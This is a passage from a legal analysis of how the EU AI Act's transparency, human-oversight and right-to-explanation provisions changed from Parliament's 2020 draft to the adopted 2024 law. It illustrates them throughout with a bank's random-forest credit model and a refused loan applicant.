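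This was a much plainer demand for a ban than anything in the white paper, and in one respect it went further than the ban in Wallace's report, which covered only high-risk uses. The union's rule would have applied to any learned model that decides about a person, including the one that refused the loan. But like Parliament's 2017 demand for comprehensible computations, the rule depends on how one word is read, in this case "explainable". If an after-the-fact explanation is enough, the bank can keep using its forest model.

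Few others seem to have shared the union's position, although the evidence is indirect. Renda and colleagues read 408 position papers from the consultation and noted up to three main arguments in each, without a fixed list of topics. The most common subject was the definition of "high-risk", which at least 74 papers called unclear or in need of improvement. At least 52 discussed the voluntary quality label, another 52 liability, and 42 fundamental rights. Discrimination and bias came up in 21 and human oversight in seven. Explainability is not among the themes in their summary.

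Some papers may still have raised explainability. This count would not have included it if it was a paper's fourth point, and a coder might have filed a demand for explanations under "information" or "oversight". Renda and colleagues also searched every paper for views on fixed topics, including the white paper's requirements. Human oversight had the most mentions, with 109, followed by training data with 97 and record-keeping with 94. Seven papers asked for additional requirements, for example on the design of AI systems. The study gives a count for only one ban, on remote biometric identification in public places. At least 19 papers supported it, and seven more supported a temporary halt. Almost half of those calling for the ban were NGOs. Of the 34 business papers that discussed the technology, one supported a ban.

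### Other answers to the problem of opacity

Several organisations wrote about explainability and wanted something milder than a ban. In its response to the white paper, the Scottish Government asked for a wider discussion of what minimum standards of transparency and explainability would be appropriate, especially for decisions that public authorities make about individuals under statute and for life-critical decisions in health care. It added that researchers were still working on the subject. A minimum standard could become a ban in practice, because systems that didn't meet it would be unlawful, but the Scottish Government did not propose where to set it.

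The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian research organisation, recommended that the degree of explainability required should depend on where a system is used. A loan model, for example, might need a good deal more than a film recommender, which might need none. The institute also wanted a process for individuals to appeal against an AI system's decision. An appeal could matter more to a rejected loan applicant than an explanation, if the person hearing it can overturn the result.

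Researchers at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI emphasised outside checks, recommending that auditing help to determine degrees of transparency and hold systems to account, "regardless of the standard for explainability" (Stanford HAI, 2020). Audits do not have to wait for better methods of explanation. An auditor can submit thousands of invented applications to the forest, change only the sex of the applicant, and see whether the votes change. This can reveal discrimination without explaining any individual refusal, so it may be of little help to an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned her down.

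Human rights groups focused on assessment and on uses they considered dangerous. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital-rights organisation, cited a call by the network European Digital Rights for mandatory human rights impact assessments. The Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants, whose reply Tallberg and colleagues quote, objected to AI in policing, immigration control and public services that lacked adequate transparency or democratic oversight. It also objected to the use of the technology on migrants in the first place, and wanted a trusted outsider rather than the provider to verify compliance.

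The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which had a seat on the Commission's expert group, welcomed the white paper and offered to propose a "balanced yet effective" framework. In a passage quoted by Tallberg and colleagues, it warned against burdensome requirements for companies that serve global markets. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft (2020), which represents the German banking associations, replied on the Commission's form, as did the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU). According to AmCham EU's *Supporting document to the consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the chamber also sent an extra paper so that its members could give a more detailed view of the main points.

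In *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) compared the replies with the finished Act and found that demands about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility match its text more closely than broad ethical or strategic claims do. Lake does not claim that the replies caused the wording. One possible reason for the closer match is that an official can check whether an audit or a technical file exists, which gives such demands an advantage over a general wish for understandable AI. The union's prohibition was concrete enough to write into a law, but an official enforcing it would have needed a test for "explainable", which nobody had supplied.

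### What respondents said against the milder duties

The white paper did not propose a ban, so its critics focused on the duties it did propose. They raised many objections to record-keeping. Renda and colleagues report complaints that full records are difficult to keep because developers train neural networks by repeated trial, with many versions of the data and software. For systems already in use, some old datasets no longer existed and nobody could recreate them. Other respondents feared that records would expose trade secrets, or that storing personal data would conflict with people's right to have it deleted.

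Some respondents also criticised human oversight, pointing out that a person cannot step in quickly enough when a car has to avoid an accident, and that human intervention can make an accurate output worse. Companies argued that business customers already received the information they needed, and that a duty to share more could put intellectual property at risk. These objections came from a minority. At least 23% of all the position papers broadly agreed with the Commission's approach to the requirements and at least 12% disagreed, while more than half did not discuss it. At least 31% of business papers agreed.

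Renda and colleagues also estimated the cost of each requirement for an AI product that takes €170,000 to develop. Under the heading of information, they listed several measures beyond those in the white paper that a future regulation could include. One was to design systems "in a transparent and explainable way", so that operators could understand how a system reached its output. Another was to explain an individual decision to the affected person on request.

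They estimated that the information requirement would cost €3,627, or 6,800 minutes of work at €32 an hour, for tasks such as writing instructions and answering queries. That estimate excludes the cost of redesigning a system to make it explainable. They found little academic literature on redesign costs and thought that only companies in the market could supply a reliable figure. The estimate therefore leaves out what the bank would spend to replace the forest with a model that people can follow.

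## How the wording changed from Parliament's 2020 request to the 2024 law

Four months after the white paper consultation closed, the European Parliament sent the Commission a complete draft of the law it wanted. In 2017 Parliament had demanded comprehensible computations only in a political paragraph, not in its recommendations for legislation. This time it wrote explainability into a draft article and made national authorities responsible for checking compliance.

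The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs finished the draft on 8 October 2020. Article 8 of this draft, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), required anyone who developed, deployed or used a high-risk system to do so "in an easily explainable manner". Parliament adopted the draft with some changes on 20 October, by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions, according to its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020).

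If lending had counted as high-risk, the bank would have struggled to show that its forest of 3,000 decision trees complied, because even the forest's builders cannot easily explain why it refused a loan. National authorities would have assessed each high-risk system and then monitored it. Article 8 also required that people be able to switch off the functions of a system that broke the rules. Read strictly, Article 8 banned opaque systems in high-risk uses, although it did not use the word "ban".

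Parliament probably did not mean this strictly enough to outlaw black box algorithms. Article 8 required a system to be explainable so that others could review its technical processes. An inspector can review how a provider built and tested a random forest without learning why it refused one applicant. According to a recital, the necessary degree of explainability depends on the context and on how serious an error would be, and auditability, traceability and transparency should address "any possible unintelligibility". That phrase implies that some lawful systems would remain unintelligible. In the resolution itself, the committee conceded that nobody can always explain why a model reached a result, "black box algorithms being a case in point".

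"Easily explainable" is vague, and judges could have used the recital to interpret it. They might therefore have allowed the random forest if its provider had kept good records.

The draft articles would have helped the applicant little, because they gave people a right to seek redress for harm caused by an unlawful system but no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The European Parliament came closer to giving that right in the resolution, where the committee wrote that consumers should have a right to information about the "reasoning" of algorithmic systems and about how to contest their decisions. As in 2017, Parliament put the more generous wording outside the part drafted as law.

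### The options in the Commission's impact assessment

The Commission published its own proposal on 21 April 2021, together with an assessment of the alternatives. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), its staff compared five options:

- a voluntary label
- separate rules for particular sectors
- binding requirements for high-risk uses
- binding requirements for high-risk uses, with codes of conduct for other uses
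- binding requirements for all AI, whatever the risk

These options differ in how many systems they cover and in whether the rules are compulsory. None is defined by whether people can understand a system, and none has a title that mentions a ban on opaque models or a duty to make models explainable. Staff may still have considered a duty to explain as one of the binding requirements, or rejected a ban among the options they discarded early. The proposal itself combined binding requirements for high-risk uses with codes of conduct for the rest, and it did not ban opaque systems.

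The executive summary, *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, says that "specific characteristics of certain AI systems" create new risks to safety and fundamental rights and make existing risks more likely or more severe. It does not name the characteristics there, but opacity was very probably one of them, since the white paper had listed it as such. If so, staff were treating opacity as a cause of risk, as the white paper had, rather than as a wrong in itself. On that view, an opaque system is acceptable if other measures reduce the risk enough.

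European Commission staff stated in a footnote that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning they carried out instructions written by programmers. If that was right, a ban on opaque systems would have left much of the market unaffected in 2021, because people can often understand written rules. But the staff also described learning systems as the focus of recent development, so a ban would have affected more products every year.

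### Four versions of the transparency article

Article 13 of the proposal dealt with transparency towards the organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as a bank. The drafts called this organisation the "user", and the adopted Act calls it the "deployer". The Council and Parliament each rewrote the article's main sentence, but the negotiators then restored the Commission's wording almost exactly.

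| Version | What transparency had to make possible | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Interpreting the output and using it appropriately | Users |
| Council's position, December 2022 | Understanding the system and using it appropriately | Users |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Reasonably understanding how the system functions, with all available technical means used to make its output interpretable | Providers and users |
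| Adopted Act, 2024 | Interpreting the output and using it appropriately | Deployers |

The Commission required the operation of a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret its output. This was much weaker than Parliament's 2020 phrase, "easily explainable", which described the system itself and set a high standard. "Sufficiently" sets no fixed standard, so the transparency required depends on what the bank's staff need to interpret an output.

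The proposal did not define "interpret" either. Suppose a loan officer sees that 1,380 trees voted "repay" and 1,620 voted "default". If she knows that the majority decides and that the forest is wrong in 6% of cases, she can interpret the result as a close one that deserves a second look, but she cannot tell which facts about the applicant caused it. The provider can comply by supplying a page of instructions if that level of interpretation is enough, but has to add an explanation method or sell a simpler model if she also needs to know the causes.

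#### The Council's version

The member states agreed their position after about nineteen months and several compromise drafts. Article 13 of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) no longer required that users be able to interpret the output. It required transparency that would enable users "to understand and use the system appropriately" and help users and providers meet their other obligations.

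This probably weakened the duty, because an officer can understand in general that a system takes the majority vote of 3,000 decision trees without knowing how to interpret one refusal. The case is not clear-cut, though. Understanding a system sounds more demanding than interpreting an output, and the Council kept requirements about interpretation elsewhere. Instructions for use had to describe technical measures that help users interpret outputs, and the article on human oversight still required overseers to be able to interpret outputs correctly.

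The Council of the EU wanted to change the law's scope in a way that could have mattered more to the applicant than the change to Article 13. It wanted to judge systems by how much their output mattered to the final decision, and to exclude those whose output was "purely accessory". If the bank could have shown that its officers really made the decisions and that the forest's vote was a minor aid, none of the duties for high-risk systems would have applied.

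#### Parliament's version

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The official text shows each amendment beside the Commission's wording (European Parliament, 2023).

The most important amendment defined transparency in Article 13. It required a provider putting a high-risk system on the market to use "all technical means available in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of art" to ensure that both the provider and the user could interpret the system's output. The user also had to know in general how the system worked and what data it processed, and be able to explain its decisions to the people affected.

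The amendment required "all" available means, so the forest's provider would apparently have had to use both altered test applications and simpler imitation models if engineers generally recognised both as ways of explaining a refusal. Under the Commission's wording, the provider could have stopped once users could interpret the output sufficiently.

The amendment did not settle whether the provider could sell the forest if it had tried everything and bank staff still could not interpret the forest's votes. The sale was lawful if the amendment required only the provider's best efforts, but unlawful if the requirement that technical means "ensure" interpretable output was read strictly. Under the stricter reading, Parliament had again written something close to a ban, as it had three years earlier with the phrase "easily explainable".

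The points table, which anyone can add up, is itself an available technical means of making credit decisions interpretable. If "all technical means" includes the choice of model, the provider should have sold the table instead of the forest, even if the forest predicted defaults better. This reading is stricter than Rudin's rule, which lets a bank keep a black box if no interpretable model performs as well. The provider could have replied that Article 15 required an appropriate level of accuracy and that the table fell short. Parliament included no rule for weighing the accuracy requirement against the interpretability requirement.

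The reference to the state of the art would have made the duty stricter over time without new legislation. A system sold in 2023 would have been held to the methods engineers accepted that year, and one sold in 2030 to those accepted by then. The words "generally acknowledged" would have protected providers from having to adopt every promising technique in a research paper, but somebody would have had to decide when a technique qualified.

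In a new recital, the European Parliament observed that many AI systems rely on abstract mathematical relationships that humans find hard to understand, monitor and trace back to particular inputs. It called this the "black box element". In the same recital, it warned that simpler techniques such as decision trees might also leave legal gaps, especially in combination with machine learning, so a bank could not have escaped the law by arguing that its random forest is made of decision trees.

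The Commission had proposed giving authorities access to a system's source code where necessary. Parliament replaced this with access to the trained model and its parameters, once an authority had exhausted other reasonable ways of checking compliance. For a learned model, this is often more useful than the source code, because the code that trained the forest contains none of the patterns learned from past loans. Those patterns are in the questions and cut-off values of the 3,000 trees. With these, an inspector could run test applications through the forest, but she could not follow it any more easily than the bank's staff can.

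Some changes loosened the requirements. The Commission's text required instructions for use to be "complete", while Parliament required this only "to the extent possible". Parliament also wanted users to "reasonably" understand the system, and providers to warn of circumstances "clearly" known to affect accuracy.

#### The adopted version

Negotiators dropped the rule on all available technical means. The adopted text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, keeps the main sentence from the Commission's 2021 proposal but replaces "users" with "deployers". The Commission's July 2026 consolidation marks no later change to the article.

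| Parliament's position in June 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Provider uses all available technical means to make output interpretable | Dropped |
| Provider as well as user can interpret the output | Only the deployer |
| User generally knows how the system works | Not in Article 13, but a recital has a similar aim |
| User can explain decisions to the people affected | Dropped from Article 13 |
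| Instructions describe how far the system can explain its decisions | Kept in different words |

The last row covers one item in the list of what instructions for use must contain. Parliament wanted them to give "the degree to which the AI system can provide an explanation" for its decisions. The adopted Act requires them to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose forest has no such capability can presumably answer that the item does not apply. Parliament's version also left some room for that answer, because the same list began with "where appropriate".

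Unlike the three earlier versions, the European Commission text also requires instructions to include, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The negotiators dropped the most demanding rule about making systems interpretable and added one about telling the bank how to read their output. The provider of the forest can meet the new rule in writing, for example by explaining that fewer than 1,500 votes for "repay" means refusal and that results near that threshold are less reliable.

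Recital 72 of the Act gives "opacity and complexity" as the reason for requiring transparency, and states that high-risk systems should be designed so that deployers can understand how they work. Parliament wanted Article 13 itself to require something close to this. A recital creates no duty, but a court could take it into account if it had to decide whether "interpret" means reading a score or knowing the reasons behind it.

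### The oversight clause

Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, also covers interpretation. It lists five abilities for overseers, including the ability to interpret outputs correctly. The wording of this point changed much less than the main sentence of Article 13. The European Parliament reworded only the first and last of the five abilities, and the Council's wording of this one became law with only two extra commas.

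The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the bank receive the random forest in a form that lets the loan officer "correctly interpret" its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This looks like a weaker version of Parliament's rule on technical means, since both refer to what is available. Parliament's rule obliged the provider to use those means, whereas Article 14 mentions available tools only as an example of what to take into account and does not require the provider to supply any particular one.

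The word "correctly" in Article 14 does set a limit. An officer who reads 1,380 votes out of 3,000 as a 46% chance that the applicant will repay may be wrong, because a share of votes is not necessarily a probability. If the provider's screen encourages that mistake, the provider has a problem under Article 14, even though it isn't required to make the forest easier to follow.

Negotiators argued more over how well overseers must know the system as a whole:

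- The Commission's proposal required them to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations.
- The Council removed "fully".
- Parliament wrote "sufficiently understand" and limited the duty to "relevant" capacities and limitations.
- The adopted Act has "properly understand" and keeps "relevant".

Removing "fully" weakened the duty but also made it more realistic. Nobody fully understands the limitations of a forest of decision trees built on 80 facts about each borrower, because there are too many combinations to test. Applied literally, "fully" might have excluded a greater number of opaque systems than anything in the Commission's Article 13. But the Commission's text required overseers to be able to do these things only "as appropriate to the circumstances". The Council and Parliament both added that the measures should be proportionate, and the final text kept that addition.

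The adopted Act restored some of what the Council of the EU had cut. The Commission had wanted overseers to monitor a system so that they could detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The Council reduced this to monitoring the system's operation, without naming a purpose, but the Act again mentions detecting and addressing anomalies. The Act left out Parliament's proposed exception to the stop button requirement, which would have applied where human interference increased the risks or harmed performance.

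### The right to an explanation

Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the Council's position gave an applicant the right to ask why a bank had refused her. The closest of the improvements the Council listed for affected persons was the chance to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale. If the authority took up her complaint, it could look for a breach of the Act, but it would not have to tell her the reasons for the refusal.

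The European Parliament introduced the right to an explanation in June 2023 as Article 68c, and it became Article 86 of the Act. It is the clearest case of a duty that grew during the legislative process, although the final version, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, is narrower than Parliament wanted.

| | Parliament's Article 68c | Adopted Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All high-risk systems | Those in the Act's list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure |
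| Harm the person must see | To health, safety, fundamental rights, socio-economic well-being or other rights under the Act | To health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Strength of the claim | A right to "request" an explanation | A right to "obtain" explanations |
| Content | The system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
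| Exceptions in other laws | Only if necessary and proportionate in a democratic society | If they comply with EU law |
| Relation to other EU rights | Applies alongside the data-protection rules | Applies only where EU law does not already provide the right |

The change in which systems are covered matters most in medicine. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as credit scoring is, or because it is part of a product that needs a safety check, such as a medical device. The right Parliament proposed covered both groups. Article 86 gives patients no right to an explanation if the system is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

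The applicant is still covered under the 2024 law, but on narrower grounds. A refused loan plainly affects someone's socio-economic well-being, and Parliament's text would have let her rely on that alone. Now she has to consider that the refusal harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This condition is easy to meet if she suspects sex discrimination but harder if she only thinks the bank misjudged her finances, although the test is what she considers to be the case.

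Article 86 also gives her no express right to the input data, the part of Parliament's version most likely to expose a simple mistake. If the bank had wrongly recorded a missed payment, a letter listing the data would have shown her the error. The law's phrase "main elements of the decision" may or may not cover that data. She can still find the mistake because data-protection law separately entitles her to see the personal data the bank holds about her, but she may have to make a second request.

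The European Commission text is stronger than Parliament's in one respect. It gives people a right to "obtain" an explanation, which means that the bank has to answer, whereas Parliament's right to "request" one might only let them ask. Parliament almost certainly did not intend the weaker reading, but the final wording removes the doubt.

The most consequential loss may be the link between Parliament's two main amendments, which is not obvious from comparing Articles 68c and 86 alone. Article 13 required the provider to make the output interpretable so that the bank could explain decisions under Article 68c, which in turn referred back to Article 13. If the bank could not explain a refusal because no one could understand the forest, it could turn to the provider.

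The adopted Act has no such link. Article 13 ties transparency to the obligations of providers and deployers, while Article 86 is among the remedies in a different chapter. The bank must give the applicant a clear and meaningful explanation, and the provider must give the bank a system whose output the bank can interpret. These duties will often require the same thing. When they don't, for instance because the officer can read the vote count but not the reasons behind it, the bank has to solve the problem itself or ask for better terms in its contract with the provider.

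### Which way the duties moved

The drafts show a retreat from banning opaque AI towards requiring documentation, but only up to April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal. The wording weakened most between Parliament's request and that proposal, before the formal legislative process had begun, as "easily explainable" became "sufficiently transparent". The expert group had already moved in the same direction in its 2019 guidelines, where it asked for less than Parliament had in 2017.

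On balance, the duties to inform and explain grew between the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the Act. The Council first took interpretation out of the main sentence of Article 13. Parliament then put it back in a far stricter form and added the right to an explanation. The final negotiations removed the strict form and narrowed the right. Compared with the proposal, the Act requires slightly less of the people who oversee a system and somewhat more in the provider's instructions. It also gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the bank, which the proposal did not include.

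A comparison that starts in June 2023 gives some support to the opposite conclusion, because the final law dropped Parliament's rule on technical means. That rule was the only one during the formal process that might have forced a provider to change an opaque model rather than just describe it. But it was only Parliament's position before negotiations with the Council, which had asked for less than the Commission.

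The 2017 and 2020 resolutions used bolder language than the Act, but they were not binding, so the bank could have ignored them. The applicant now has a weaker promise, but it is in a regulation, which the bank must follow. "Shrinking" is therefore an odd word for the move from a request to a law.

The drafts show what changed but almost never why. In a note to ministers, the Council of the EU said it had adjusted many requirements to make them "more technically feasible and less burdensome", but its examples were data quality and small companies' paperwork, not interpretability. For Articles 13 and 14, it mentioned only that some additions would help providers and users cooperate. The final wording is consistent with three explanations for why negotiators deleted Parliament's rule on technical means. They may have thought that no provider could comply with it or that "interpret" already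 covered the point, or Parliament's team may have given it up in exchange for keeping the right to an explanation.

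## What the adopted law requires of an opaque high-risk system

The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the bank and the provider of its forest of 3,000 trees both have duties. These duties were postponed and now take effect on 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the delay to an amending law of July 2026. The table shows who must provide what, and whether they could do so if nobody understood how the forest produces its votes.

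| Part of the Act | Who must provide what | Possible if nobody understands the forest? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider keeps a technical file for authorities | Yes |
| Article 12 | The provider builds in automatic logging | Yes |
| Article 13 | The provider gives the bank instructions and an output that staff can interpret | Yes, if "interpret" means reading the score correctly |
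| Article 14 | The provider equips loan officers to monitor and overrule the forest | Largely, on the same condition |
| Article 26 | The bank assigns trained staff, keeps logs and tells applicants that it uses the system | Yes |
| Article 86 | The bank explains its decision to the applicant | Only if someone can find out what mattered in her case |

### The technical file and the logs

The provider must finish the technical file before it puts the system on the market, and must keep the file up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and to give authorities the information they need to check this. Smaller providers may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

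The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which bind a provider only "as applicable" to its system. The provider has to describe the system's "general logic", what it designed the system to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". These items seem to require insight into the model, but a few sentences can cover the forest's general logic: software grew 3,000 trees from past loans, each tree votes after six questions, and the majority decides.

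The relevance of the parameters is harder to describe, because the trees may contain as many as 189,000 questions in total and nobody chose them individually. The provider would probably report which of the 80 facts about a borrower matter most across all past loans. It can measure this by scrambling one fact at a time and counting the extra errors, even if it cannot trace how the trees reached any particular refusal.

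Annex IV also requires the provider to give the rationale for its key design choices and record any trade-offs it made in order to comply. If it chose the forest over a points table because the table predicted defaults less well, that reason belongs in the file. Rudin's weaker proposal would have gone further by making the provider report how accurate an interpretable model was on the same task. Annex IV does not explicitly require the provider to try one, and the applicant will not see the rationale because it goes to authorities.

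The rest of the file depends on testing. The provider must state how accurate the forest is for particular groups of people, describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

The white paper's list of records covered how a provider built a system but not what the system later did. The European Commission's *Article 12* fills that gap by requiring that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically for as long as it exists. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, or to the bank's own monitoring, but the article doesn't list answering a rejected applicant as a purpose. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match.

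A lender's log might therefore hold all 80 facts about the applicant and every tree's vote, or little more than a time, a reference number and a result. This matters if she later asks for an explanation. To test whether lower debts would have changed the outcome, the bank needs the data it entered that day and the version of the forest it used, because retraining can change the votes. Even the fullest log would only record 18,000 answers, without giving her a reason for the result.

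### What the bank's staff receive

Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must cover seven items about the system's characteristics and performance. Three are always required: the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and the known or foreseeable risks. The other four, including the two on explaining and interpreting the output, are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". The European Commission text does not specify who decides whether an item applies. In practice the provider will decide first, and an authority may disagree later.

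These qualifiers do not apply to the article's main sentence, which requires that staff be able to interpret the output. A provider that left out all guidance as "not applicable" would still have to show that loan officers could interpret the votes without it. But the provider has considerable discretion, because the type and degree of transparency need only be "appropriate".

Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the forest "when technically feasible", specify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both. Loan officers must be able to overrule the forest, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The European Commission text requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and none of the three depends on understanding the model.

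Knowing when to overrule the forest is much harder. Suppose the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake. An officer with the points table sees a zero in that row and can check the payment record. An officer with the forest sees 1,380 votes against 1,620 and perhaps a warning that close results are unreliable. She may well reopen the file, but nothing directs her to the payment record. The law gives her the same power to overrule either system, but she is much more likely to use it well with the table.

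The bank has duties of its own under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the forest presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority, and suspend its use.

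Deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks instead keep them as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires, and a bank that follows that law's internal governance rules also counts as having monitored its AI system. The bank must assess the forest's impact on fundamental rights before using it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* applies this duty to public authorities and anyone who scores creditworthiness or prices insurance.

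### What the applicant receives

Article 26 also requires the bank to tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system in a decision about her, even if the system only assists an officer. As *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022, since revised) points out, people ask for an explanation to learn how an AI system affected them, but they can claim their right to one only if they already know that it did. The notice eases this problem by telling the applicant that software was involved.

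Article 86 then entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This duty falls on the bank as the deployer, although most of the Act's duties fall on providers. According to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, this is because only the deployer has the context to know what part the system played. The bank will still have to ask its vendor how the technology works.

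According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, the right to an explanation arises when a decision is "based mainly upon" the system's output, which is narrower than the article's "on the basis of". The recital also says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which supports requiring more than a formality.

The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An analysis published by AlgoSoc describes it as overshadowed by its equivalent in the General Data Protection Regulation. If the forest refused the applicant without any real human involvement, she would probably have to rely on that regulation first. It would also let her demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

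### Describing a model and explaining a decision

Disagreements about what the Act requires often come from conflating two kinds of explanation. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Maxwell and Dumas call an explanation of the whole system "global" and an explanation of a particular output "local".

Suppose the provider's scrambling test shows that, across the 400,000 past loans, length of employment matters most and debt ratio comes fifth. The applicant has held her job for years. When the bank reruns her application with altered figures, it finds that a different debt ratio would have changed the result but a different length of employment would not. Both findings are correct, but a letter based on the scrambling test would make her worry about her job instead of her debt ratio.

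Annex IV and the instructions for use mostly call for global descriptions, which the provider can write before the bank has any applicants. Article 86 concerns a decision already taken, so nobody can write the explanation in advance. Gyevnar and colleagues made a similar distinction based on timing in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023). They counted the instructions as a form of explanation given before use, and thought the oversight article seemed to require explanations after a decision as well.

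*Assessing XAI Methods against AI Act Requirements* (2026) distinguishes methods that extract information from an opaque model from methods that present this information to a reader. Finding out that the debt ratio mattered is the first kind of work, and writing the bank's letter is the second. According to the paper, legal requirements usually concern the content and a reasonable level of clarity, and leave the format open.

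### The Commission researchers' reading

In 2023, Panigutti and colleagues, a group of Commission researchers and officials, argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the Act neither requires explainable AI nor bans black-box models, but relies on documentation and human oversight. They were responding to a debate in which some people expected transparent models to replace black boxes and others thought explanation techniques might be enough for compliance. The paper also described the limitations of those techniques, which help explain why a legislator might hesitate to make them compulsory.

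According to an OECD biography, co-author Gabriele Mazzini worked on the white paper, then designed the Commission's proposal, led its drafting and was its principal adviser in the negotiations with Parliament and the Council. CERRE's *Gabriele Mazzini* also names Mazzini as the proposal's lead author. The paper is therefore good evidence of how the chief drafter understood the Commission's text. It is much weaker evidence of what Parliament and the Council meant by their changes, and it would not bind a court.

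Panigutti and colleagues analysed the proposed Act, and the Commission's proposal contained no right to an explanation. Their conclusion is easier to defend for that text than for the law as adopted.

They illustrated their argument with AI-based proctoring, in which software watches students during an exam for signs of cheating. Proctoring suits the argument because oversight can work there without interpretability. If the software flags a student, an examiner can watch the recording and see whether the student was reading notes or staring out of the window, so it hardly matters how the software picked out that moment. A loan officer can't check the forest's prediction this way, because the predicted default has not happened and never will if the bank refuses the loan.

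### The case for an implied duty to explain

*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), by contrast, treated the same draft articles (11, 13 and 14) as explainability obligations. In its interpretation, the technical file serves to prove compliance, and the oversight provisions are also meant to give users enough understanding to intervene.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) shows how open the draft was to interpretation. According to the paper, nobody could use black boxes in high-risk applications if the law required input data to be entirely traceable, but the draft arguably did not require high-risk systems to be explainable.

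The right to an explanation has since strengthened the case for an implied duty. The argument is roughly that the bank must tell the applicant the main elements of its decision. It cannot get them from a vote count, so it needs either a method for explaining the forest's votes or a model that staff can follow. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the provider to supply a system whose output the bank can interpret. If no method yields the main elements, the bank cannot lawfully base refusals on the forest, so the Act excludes the model even though it does not mention it.

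The step about the provider is the weak one, because the negotiators dropped Parliament's link between the provider's duty and the bank's. The provider can meet its duty and still leave the bank unable to meet its own.

How much the bank must tell the applicant is also in dispute. The consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* interprets Article 86 more narrowly, arguing that it should reveal why a human chose to rely on the system's output, while the data-protection right should uncover the system's logic. The paper adds that no court has yet ruled on Article 86.

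Some press coverage has presented the implied duty as something close to a ban. Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) told businesses that they must "dismantle the 'black box'" or face exclusion from the European market, and gave a deadline of June 2026 that was never in the Act. As with the *Science* report six years earlier, readers could easily have inferred a ban that is not in the legal text.

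### Three letters to the applicant

The simplest letter the bank could send would tell the applicant that software compared her application with past loans and predicted a default, that the software is right in 94% of cases, and that an officer reviewed the result and agreed. This covers the system's role. If Article 86 is only about why a human relied on the output, the letter may also cover the main elements of the decision, and nobody needs to know how the forest works internally. But the applicant could not use this letter to contest a refusal, so it fits poorly with the purpose given in the recital.

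In a better letter, the bank explains after the fact that she would have got the loan if her monthly repayments had been €140 lower. It can confirm this by rerunning her application with the lower figure, without understanding how the random forest works.

If the forest would also have approved her without the missed payment, a letter that mentions only her debts will not alert her to the clerical error. The bank can reduce this risk by altering each of the 80 facts in turn, which takes a few hundred runs at most. This check misses cases where only a combination of changes would alter the decision, but the law requires only the main elements.

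*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that communicate explanations of individual outputs, and suggests they could help with the requirements of Article 13. If providers supplied such cards, banks could draw on them when answering requests under Article 86.

In the third letter, the loan officer writes that the bank considers the applicant's debts too high and is concerned about the missed payment. The applicant can understand and dispute both reasons, but they may have little to do with why the bank refused the loan. If the officer would have approved it had the forest voted "repay", she found these reasons afterwards to justify the refusal. An authority could detect this by checking how often she approves applicants with similar debts when the forest votes in their favour. If she did decide for herself, the decision may not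 have been "based mainly upon" the forest's output, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, finds current methods of generating explanations inadequate. It argues for a broad interpretation of the word "explanation" and prefers the term "justifiable AI". A broad interpretation could include the officer's reasons, but it would have to exclude reasons that played no part in the refusal.

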